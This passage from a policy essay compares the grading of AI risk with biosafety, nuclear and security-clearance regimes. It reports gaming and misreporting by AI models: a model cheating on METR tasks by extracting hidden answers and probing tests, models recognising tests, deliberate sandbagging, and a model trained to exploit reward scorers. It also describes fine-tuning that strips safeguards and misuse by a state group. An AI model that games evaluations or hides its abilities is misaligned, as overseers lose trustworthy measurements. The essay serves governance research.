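The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts:

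| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the three robust. Better access to the model wouldn't have settled which to use, because that depends on what the grade is for. A company that wants software written to its instructions should count cheating as failure, but a regulator worried about hackers might not, since a criminal wouldn't mind a model breaking rules. Still, stealing the answer to a 200-hour task doesn't show that a model can do 200 hours of work.

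METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

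### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would with a real user. Either would make a dangerous model look safer.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It collected 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 of them from tests, and asked each model where they came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the older ones.

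Elicitation affected this measurement too. Li and colleagues found that using one fixed set of questions for every model, as earlier researchers had, could understate a model's score by up to 8 percentage points. They also measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked. A model with this skill might never use it, or might recognise a test and still behave normally.

Developers sometimes check what a model writes for signs that it is aware of being tested, but this can mislead them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AISI comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so anyone relying on unprompted remarks would have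 thought awareness was falling.

Researchers can look inside the model instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that all of them represented tests and real use differently in at least some of their layers. But a tester needs access to a model's activations to check this. The same circular problem therefore returns at a later stage, because a tester may need deep access to find out whether a model's failure on a test was genuine.

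METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It said that ruling this out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

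The danger of a model also depends on what people can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little experience of lab work. About half were randomly assigned to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

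The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The researchers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

The trial did not show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with language models tended to get further through the individual steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others.

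The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Access might therefore have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about a quarter. A regulator couldn't choose between a low level and a high one on this evidence.

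Unskilled use of the models may have held the novices back. Two-fifths of those with language models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with more practice or newer models might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### How many teams should test a model?

If one test can easily miss a dangerous ability, more testers should help. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of finding the ability, and the teams' results are independent. The chance that at least one team finds it is:

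chance of discovery = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of teams

Three teams find a model's danger 27% of the time, and 30 teams find it 96% of the time. This is a strong argument for letting many researchers test a model before anyone decides it is safe.

The calculation assumes that teams fail independently of one another. Real teams often share prompts, benchmarks and software, so they may miss the same things. If an ability appears only above 30 million tokens and every team stops at 10 million, 30 teams will miss it just as three would.

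The last column of the table below assumes a 50% chance of a shared blind spot, meaning that nobody's methods can reveal the ability. Otherwise each team has a 20% chance of finding it, so a single team's overall chance is still 10%.

| Number of teams | Chance of discovery, independent teams | Chance of discovery, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
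| 30 | 96% | 50% |

Ten independent teams do better than 30 that share a blind spot, so a developer should look for teams with different methods and give them enough time. Charnock and colleagues say that teams with three weeks or less tend to fall back on public benchmarks and shared prompts, because they can't build their own tests in that time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

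The same formula shows that adding teams also raises the risk of a leak. If each team had a 1% chance of leaking something dangerous, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three teams and 26% with 30. Hosted access could make each leak less likely and less serious, but a developer still has a reason not to admit everyone.

Under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary testing, US officials use a classified benchmark for hacking skills to decide which models they ask to examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper suggests using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money and already have secure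 facilities.

### How the older regimes deal with doubt

Nuclear regulators rarely have this problem, because they can categorize a batch of plutonium by measuring it, without finding out whether it would work in a bomb. No such measurement exists for a model's weights, which is a strong reason not to copy the nuclear thresholds.

Officials who classify secrets can usually read the information before they choose a level, though they may misjudge the damage that a leak would do. When they have significant doubt about the level, Executive Order 13526 requires them to choose the lower one. That default would be risky for AI, where doubt is common and a low level could give many people access to a dangerous model. Nuclear weapons designs have the opposite default, because they are secret from the start.

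Biologists, though, often have to choose a biosafety level before they understand the hazard. BMBL, the American biosafety manual, says that laboratories should handle a new microbe closely related to a BSL-4 agent at BSL-4 until they have enough data to confirm or change the level.

The American advice to grow SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, only at BSL-3 was also provisional. CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2020) lists changes on five dates between May and August 2020, including new wording on isolating the virus. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020) gave the same BSL-3 advice in March, and WHO promised to revise it as necessary.

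The biosafety level for growing the virus was later lowered. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* now recommends BSL-2 as the minimum, subject to the laboratory's own risk assessment. Vaccines, treatments and widespread immunity probably contributed to the change.

### Experiments that create the danger they measure

Modified organisms are harder to grade, because the effect of a change may not be known until someone makes it. In 2001 Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues reported that they had added a gene to mousepox while trying to develop a contraceptive for mice. The altered virus unexpectedly killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated.

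Gain-of-function research in biology has the same circular problem. To find out whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread between mammals, researchers made a version that did. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of projects that officials "reasonably anticipated" would create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.

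Officials and scientists can disagree about what to anticipate. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded experiments with modified bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance. The NIH decided in advance that the work didn't need the special review, because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect humans. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to report immediately if a modified virus grew ten times as much as expected.

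In 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth said it had disclosed the result in 2018. The NIH also said that the viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. The dispute shows that a provisional grade protects people only if someone reports the surprising result and officials act on it.

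### "Cannot rule out"

AI developers now grade some models provisionally as well. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI tightened its controls on a model in development, because neither company could rule out a dangerous capability. This resembles the BMBL rule for relatives of BSL-4 agents, since developers also look at earlier models and the general trend. METR, by contrast, used the trend to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol was unlikely to be far beyond its rivals.

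Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to reject the biosafety comparison altogether. Biologists have a reasonable method for working with hazards they don't fully understand. They start at a high biosafety level, collect data and revise the level. But three differences make that method harder to use for AI.

At a high biosafety level, qualified scientists can still grow the organism, sequence it and infect animals with it, as long as they have the right laboratory. If an AI regime responded to doubt about a model's danger by cutting off outside researchers, it would lose the evidence it needed to correct the model's grade. It could follow biology more closely by letting a varied group of evaluators fine-tune the model and read its activations on isolated machines. The provisional grade would then set the precautions for their work, and the evaluators themselves would go through separate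 checks.

Lowering a grade is also harder for AI. A virus can behave differently in a dish and in a human body, but it can't recognise an experiment and hold back, as a model might. If a hundred tests find no dangerous capability in a model, the developer still has to consider whether the model recognised the tests or the testers used too few tokens. Better measurements of how much each kind of access reveals would help. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues found little evidence on this, and recommended running evaluations across different kinds of access and flagging any discrepancies. If white-box tests rarely found anything that black-box tests had missed, a black-box test that found no danger would be more reassuring.

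Finally, models change faster than most pathogens. Laboratories still work with SARS-CoV-2, so they benefit from the lower biosafety level. By the time researchers had enough evidence to lower an AI model's grade, the developer might already have replaced the model, and an equally capable open model might be available to anyone. A provisional grade could therefore last for most of a model's useful life, so researchers would need a way to work under it from the start.

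## The same access serves safety research and attack

Researchers who study a model under a provisional grade need access that an attacker would also want. They may ask for a version that doesn't refuse, permission to train it further, or help finding software flaws, and a criminal could make an identical request. Because this access is dual use, a rule based only on the type of access can't separate good uses from bad ones.

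### Three requests that could come from either side

When a model refuses a question, a tester can't tell whether it could have answered. Refusals also hinder ordinary security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of requests for advanced hacking help, such as getting past a login or gaining extra privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. A criminal who broke into an approved account would get the same answers as a bank's security team.

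Fine-tuning lets a researcher test whether a dangerous ability is gone or only hidden, as the student in Brazil wanted to do. It also lets anyone train away a model's refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than a dollar. They also found that customers could weaken the safeguards somewhat by accident, even with harmless training data. Inspecting the data offers only limited protection. In 2024 Danny Halawi, Alexander Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker could build a harmful dataset in which every example looked innocent.

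Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in programs, and both often go on to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. A defender may do this to prove that the flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A company could use that exploit to check its own repairs, and a thief could use it to attack any machine that didn't yet have the update. The two uses differ in whether the machine's owner agreed, which the code doesn't show.

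Experts can disagree even about a single output. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, partly because of a reported way around its safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the report involved only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution. It said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but others can repeat the comparison.

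The risk therefore depends on the user as well as the access. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) asked developers to assess each kind of access for each group of users, and to publish how they decide. They also warned that giving safety organisations too little access could delay research and so increase later risks. They noted that OpenAI's safety policy at the time mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but included no criteria for who counted as trusted. By late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published some criteria.

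### Project Glasswing, and one model under two names

Anthropic first chose the trusted parties itself. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, giving organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic later added about 150 more, in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

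R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that in the first month Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and that about 50 partners flagged more than 10,000 serious flaws. Criminals with the same list could have used it to break into systems.

In June Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone can use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called safety classifiers screen requests for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it.

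Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It decided to divert most biology and chemistry questions, harmless or not. One of its tests shows why a narrower filter is hard to build. The model was good at predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

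Anthropic sets access conditions for each combination of user and subject, whereas a scale that grades whole models would have to give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same grade. It planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place. This resembles the compartments that governments use for state secrets. Anthropic has continued to release paired models, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

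### Who qualifies, and for what

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people who could show they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Anthropic has three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

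| Tier | Who may apply | What the approved user receives | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals aged 18 or over, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, but usually not the newest | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber | Review of the organisation and its planned work |
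| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Help with incident response, malware analysis and confirming flaws | Identity check and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Help with authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Evidence of earlier security work; the organisation states that it does background checks |
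| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Help with authorised tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |

At the lower tiers, checks on individuals mainly establish who they are. OpenAI's process includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The higher tiers depend more on previous work. For example, a penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an accreditation or with public credit for a flaw it recently discovered. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer because of demand. By comparison, an American security clearance often takes months.

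Neither company's description of these tiers mentions fine-tuning or reading activations. The programmes help people use a model to protect other software, and a researcher who wants to study the model itself has to make a separate arrangement with the developer.

### What outsiders say about the terms

Users complained about refusals first. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* that commercial models could refuse to analyse an exploit even when the researcher had the product owner's permission. Approved access doesn't always solve this. In August OpenAI found that Blue access only raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on its test of advanced requests from 1.5% to 2.0%. Blue helps with more routine defence, but some researchers complain that its limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according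 to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

Other critics object to how the companies decide. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what someone can do after a refusal. It adds that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have been given. On refusals, OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. The company also removed access from some individual Blue users because of a fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again but didn't guarantee they would be approved.

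Four employees of the American internet provider Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, want public rules to determine who gets access, instead of leaving the choice to AI companies. Their model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the software's maker and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing. The rules would set out who is eligible, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who enforces the rules. They argue that selection by companies leaves gaps because no AI company knows all the software that power grids, banks and telephone networks depend on. Comcast would probably benefit from such a framework, but the gap is real. Since they wrote, Anthropic has published criteria that settle much of who is eligible, though it can still withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity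 that breaks its policies.

Choosing who gets access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into the products they sell. A small security firm that fails to qualify for access could end up buying the capability from a larger rival.

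### What deep access adds to an audit

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors can't find enough of a model's problems just by asking it questions. If they are right, developers can't refuse deeper access to everyone without weakening audits. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a bad answer, while one with black-box access has to guess. Casper and colleagues suggested secure interfaces and rooms to reduce the risk of leaks. They relied on earlier technical research and didn't run audits to compare the two kinds of access.

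In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting errors in the systems that score a model's answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. With so few teams, the experiment can't show how much the weights contributed and how much the data did.

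A larger exercise at AISI, which Jordan Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025, had more mixed results. One group prepared five models, training some of them to underperform on purpose, and another group tried to identify those. Questioning the models wasn't enough, and reading their activations looked promising at first but proved unreliable. Fine-tuning on a single correct example consistently restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been trained to underperform. Fine-tuning worked best at bringing out hidden abilities, and an attacker would also choose it.

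Evaluators have since asked for more access to the company as well as the model. METR's account of the July attack on Hugging Face relied on the agents' messages and reasoning, which ordinary customers could not have read. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with permission to observe training and speak to staff. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

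### The H5N1 papers

Biologists have faced the dual-use problem for decades, so it doesn't by itself distinguish AI from the older hazards. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams, both funded by the NIH, hoped health officials could use the results to learn which mutations to watch for in birds. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, although doctors had probably missed many milder cases.

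In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials then looked for a way to send the full details only to scientists who needed them, but didn't find a workable one. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments in January 2012, but the pause lasted about a year.

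The board changed its mind in March, after the teams revised their papers. Fouchier's new version made clear, among other things, that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and granted it in April. Both papers were published in full by the end of June.

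The board had reviewed the work after the viruses existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. US policy has since moved the review earlier. From March 2012, federal agencies had to check the projects they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins, and a later policy required research institutions to do their own reviews. In May 2024 the White House combined these rules with those on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Under the combined policy, scientists identify risky work when they propose it, their institution reviews it, and the funding agency approves a plan to reduce the risk. The agency's parent department must also review the most dangerous projects.

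That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The deadline passed in September without a replacement.

All these policies rely mainly on federal research money for enforcement. A university that ignores them can lose its grants, but a frontier AI developer gets its money from investors and customers, so it has little grant money to lose. An equivalent rule for AI would need another penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a licence to release models.

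### Recipes and finished tools

A more careful version of the objection is that biology is dual use, but its research leaves more work to do before anyone can cause harm. Someone who reads the H5N1 papers still has to make the virus, keep it alive and spread it, and the trial with 153 novices suggests how hard such laboratory work can be. A working exploit doesn't have to be manufactured, and its owner can send copies anywhere.

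The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's latest security model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that the search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. OpenAI held a usable means of attack against each flaw until someone fixed it. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" and released it to selected Daybreak Red customers in November.

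But the distinction compares a recipe in biology with a finished product in computing. The altered viruses in Rotterdam and Wisconsin were also finished products, and anyone who stole a vial would have skipped the hardest steps. The laboratories protected the vials with locks and containment while the argument over the papers continued. Biology therefore has separate controls for the material and the knowledge, but an exploit is both material and knowledge.

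An attacker with an exploit must also find a target that runs the flawed software, reach it, and get past its defences. But these steps are digital, and AI agents can carry out many of them, as tests on AISI's simulated networks showed.

Defenders have an advantage over biologists because a software maker can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every user, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best. But the fix protects only those who install it. At a panel reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), Vaibhav Garg of Comcast, one of the four Aspen Digital writers, said that many organisations cannot check findings and install fixes at scale.

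The objection is therefore stronger on timing than on severity. After the H5N1 experiments, officials had months to argue about publishing the results, and a reader would still have needed a laboratory to use them. When a user asks a model for an exploit, any check on that user has to come before the model answers.

### Judging the user's purpose

A request doesn't show what the answer will be used for, so a developer has to look for other evidence. The most common method, checking identity, keeps out anonymous users and makes the rest easier to prosecute, but it misses a qualified person with bad intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before the evidence could be tested at trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory analysis alone couldn't settle where the anthrax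 came from. Identity checks also provide little information about who uses an account afterwards. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, argues that admitting a company to a programme doesn't show that it is ready to use the model safely.

Project review looks at the plan as well as the person. In cybersecurity, it can rely on the consent of the system's owner, which has no equivalent in biology. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Consent is less useful for open-source software, which anyone may lawfully download and search for flaws. Someone who finds a flaw that way could report it or sell it to criminals, and the project plan would be the same in either case. Reviewers also depend on applicants to tell the truth, and they can't foresee every result.

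Monitoring shows what users do with the model, whatever they promised. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. But attackers may do damage before they are detected. In late 2025, as RUSI recounts, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Anthropic, which made the model, said the group had posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and had got into a few of the targets. Monitoring can also flag the wrong people, because a researcher who tests a model's safeguards has to behave like someone trying to defeat them. Nor can it show what happens to an answer after the user copies it elsewhere.

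Controlling publication works best when a delay makes the information safe. Coordinated disclosure does this for software, because an exploit loses most of its value once users install the fix. The H5N1 case had no such fix, and neither would a method of removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, since nobody can update the copies people have already downloaded. Controlling publication also does nothing to stop people who never meant to publish.

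Some developers now avoid part of the problem by giving users a model's output without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if a user can receive only a specific output, such as a patch or a security alert. Mythos 5 scans the customer's code in the background, and the customer can't ask it for an exploit. This may be enough for a hospital that wants its software repaired, but an auditor studying how Mythos 5 responds to requests for exploits needs to be able to make those requests.

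## How many AI researchers there are and where they come from

Someone has to spend time on identity checks and project reviews for every applicant. Critics say this can't work for AI because it has too many researchers from too many countries, whereas the older regimes cover small workforces that one government can check. They have a point about dangerous pathogens, but the United States has found more than four million people eligible for a security clearance, so size doesn't set AI apart from state secrets.

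### The older workforces

Few people are allowed to handle select agents. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 active security risk assessments, roughly one for each approved person, which works out to about 39 people per institution. With so few sites, the government carried out 196 inspections that year.

BSL-4 laboratories are rare too, but many countries have them. The biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz (2023) told Congress that 27 countries had 69 such laboratories in operation, planned or under construction, up from 59 in 23 countries two years earlier. Europe had 26, Asia 20 and North America 15. Only 51 already existed, according to Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023). King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found that most of the new construction was in Asia.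 These figures don't include the number of people who work in the laboratories.

The number of civilian nuclear workers with access to enough material for a bomb is also small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses only two fuel plants to hold such quantities, which it classes as Category I. Workers at the government's own weapons plants generally need security clearances, so they belong to the cleared population.

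On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people across the US government and its contractors were eligible for a security clearance, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). Of these, 2,949,756 had access to classified information. About 1.4 million of those eligible had qualified for Top Secret.

More recent figures cover only the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, put the department's eligible population at roughly 5.5 million early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Between 2.2 and 2.4 million of those people had access. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, from the government's Performance Accountability Council, explains that the eligible count omits four intelligence agencies but includes people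 who have left their jobs and are still eligible. The number with access is therefore a better measure of the working population.

### Counting AI researchers

Nobody needs a licence to do AI research, so estimates depend on who counts as a researcher. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), uses a count of "AI authors and inventors". ThePrint (2026) attributes the figures to Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent. ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) reports 220,520 such people in the United States, 50,460 in India and about 48,500 in Germany.

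The ranking probably leaves out China, since it puts India second. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that Digital Science, a research data company, found more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. The two counts use different definitions, so adding them wouldn't give a reliable world total.

Far fewer people work on AI safety. In a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. He added up the staff of organisations he could identify, so he probably missed many academics who study safety part of the time.

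There is no official register of third-party evaluators. Many of them work for organisations of the kind McAleese counted, so they probably number in the hundreds. Anthropic's draft bill would require third-party evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, which would produce a count.

| Group | Number | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| People approved for select agents, US, 2024 | About 8,900 | Active security risk assessments |
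| People with access to classified information, US, 2019 | 2.9 million | Government staff, military personnel and contractors |
| People with access, Department of War only, early fiscal 2026 | 2.2 to 2.4 million | As above, without four intelligence agencies |
| AI researchers, US, 2025 | About 220,000 | Authors and inventors tracked by Zeki |
| AI safety workforce, worldwide, 2025 | About 1,100 | Full-time staff of known organisations, of whom about 600 do technical work |
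| Third-party evaluators | No official count | Probably hundreds of people |

American AI researchers outnumber the people approved to access select agents by about 25 to one, so treating them all like select agent scientists would require a much larger programme than the current one. But people with access to the Department of War's secrets outnumber American AI researchers by about ten to one. Even a million AI researchers worldwide would be less than half the number of people with that access.

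The group that needs access may also be much smaller than the whole field, because most AI researchers never ask to study a dangerous model without its safeguards. If only safety researchers and evaluators needed that access, the group would be smaller than the select agent workforce, even if McAleese missed several thousand people.

### Researchers' origins and workplaces

The AI research workforce differs from the cleared workforce far more in nationality than in size. Almost everyone with a US security clearance is a US citizen, but most leading AI researchers probably aren't. Few datasets record citizenship, so analysts usually use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for origin.

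About half of the researchers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most important in AI, took their first degrees in China, up from 29% in 2019. The share with American first degrees fell from 20% to 12% over the same period. City AM reports that nearly 70% of those with Chinese first degrees were still in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019.

Where researchers work shows a similar shift. The Star's *Basically a Chinese racket* (2026) reports that mainland China and Hong Kong together contributed more than half of the papers at another global AI conference this year, while the United States contributed about 32%. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of the number of researchers, since some papers have many authors and companies don't publish everything they discover.

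American institutions also depend on researchers from abroad. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, updated in 2023, found that 38% of top-tier AI researchers in US institutions were of Chinese origin, 37% were of American origin, and 25% came from elsewhere.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up a sample of 675 researchers from NeurIPS 2019 to find out whether tensions between the American and Chinese governments had driven the Chinese researchers home. They concluded that American strength in AI had endured and was built on Chinese talent. However, Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone.

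Where someone earned a first degree doesn't establish their nationality. Some people with Chinese degrees have become American citizens, and some people with American degrees are foreign nationals. These errors may not cancel out, but they would have to be very large for most top AI researchers to be US citizens.

Research on dangerous pathogens is also international, and BSL-4 laboratories operate under many governments. Biosafety levels suit this because each country can apply similar precautions to its own buildings. A scientist in Germany doesn't need the American government's approval to work in a BSL-4 laboratory there. The American select agent rules don't require citizenship either. The number of foreign AI researchers is therefore mainly an argument against modelling AI access on security clearances.

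### Why a clearance needs a citizen, a sponsor and a checkable past

A security clearance is partly a judgement about loyalty. A foreign government can pressure its citizens, for example through military service, the courts or relatives at home. The United States can also prosecute people more easily if they live there and have no other country to return to. Citizenship is a crude test of loyalty and these risks, since several of the worst American spies were citizens with clearances, but officials can check it quickly.

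Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, lets agencies give non-citizens limited access to classified information for a particular project if there are compelling reasons and the person has special expertise. The access can't go beyond what the United States would release to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life.

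That last condition would exclude many people who have done nothing wrong. Investigators can check an American applicant's credit history, police records, schools and former employers. They may be unable to check these in a country whose government won't cooperate, and asking could alert its intelligence service. A missing record leaves the adjudicator without evidence that the applicant is safe, even if the applicant poses no danger.

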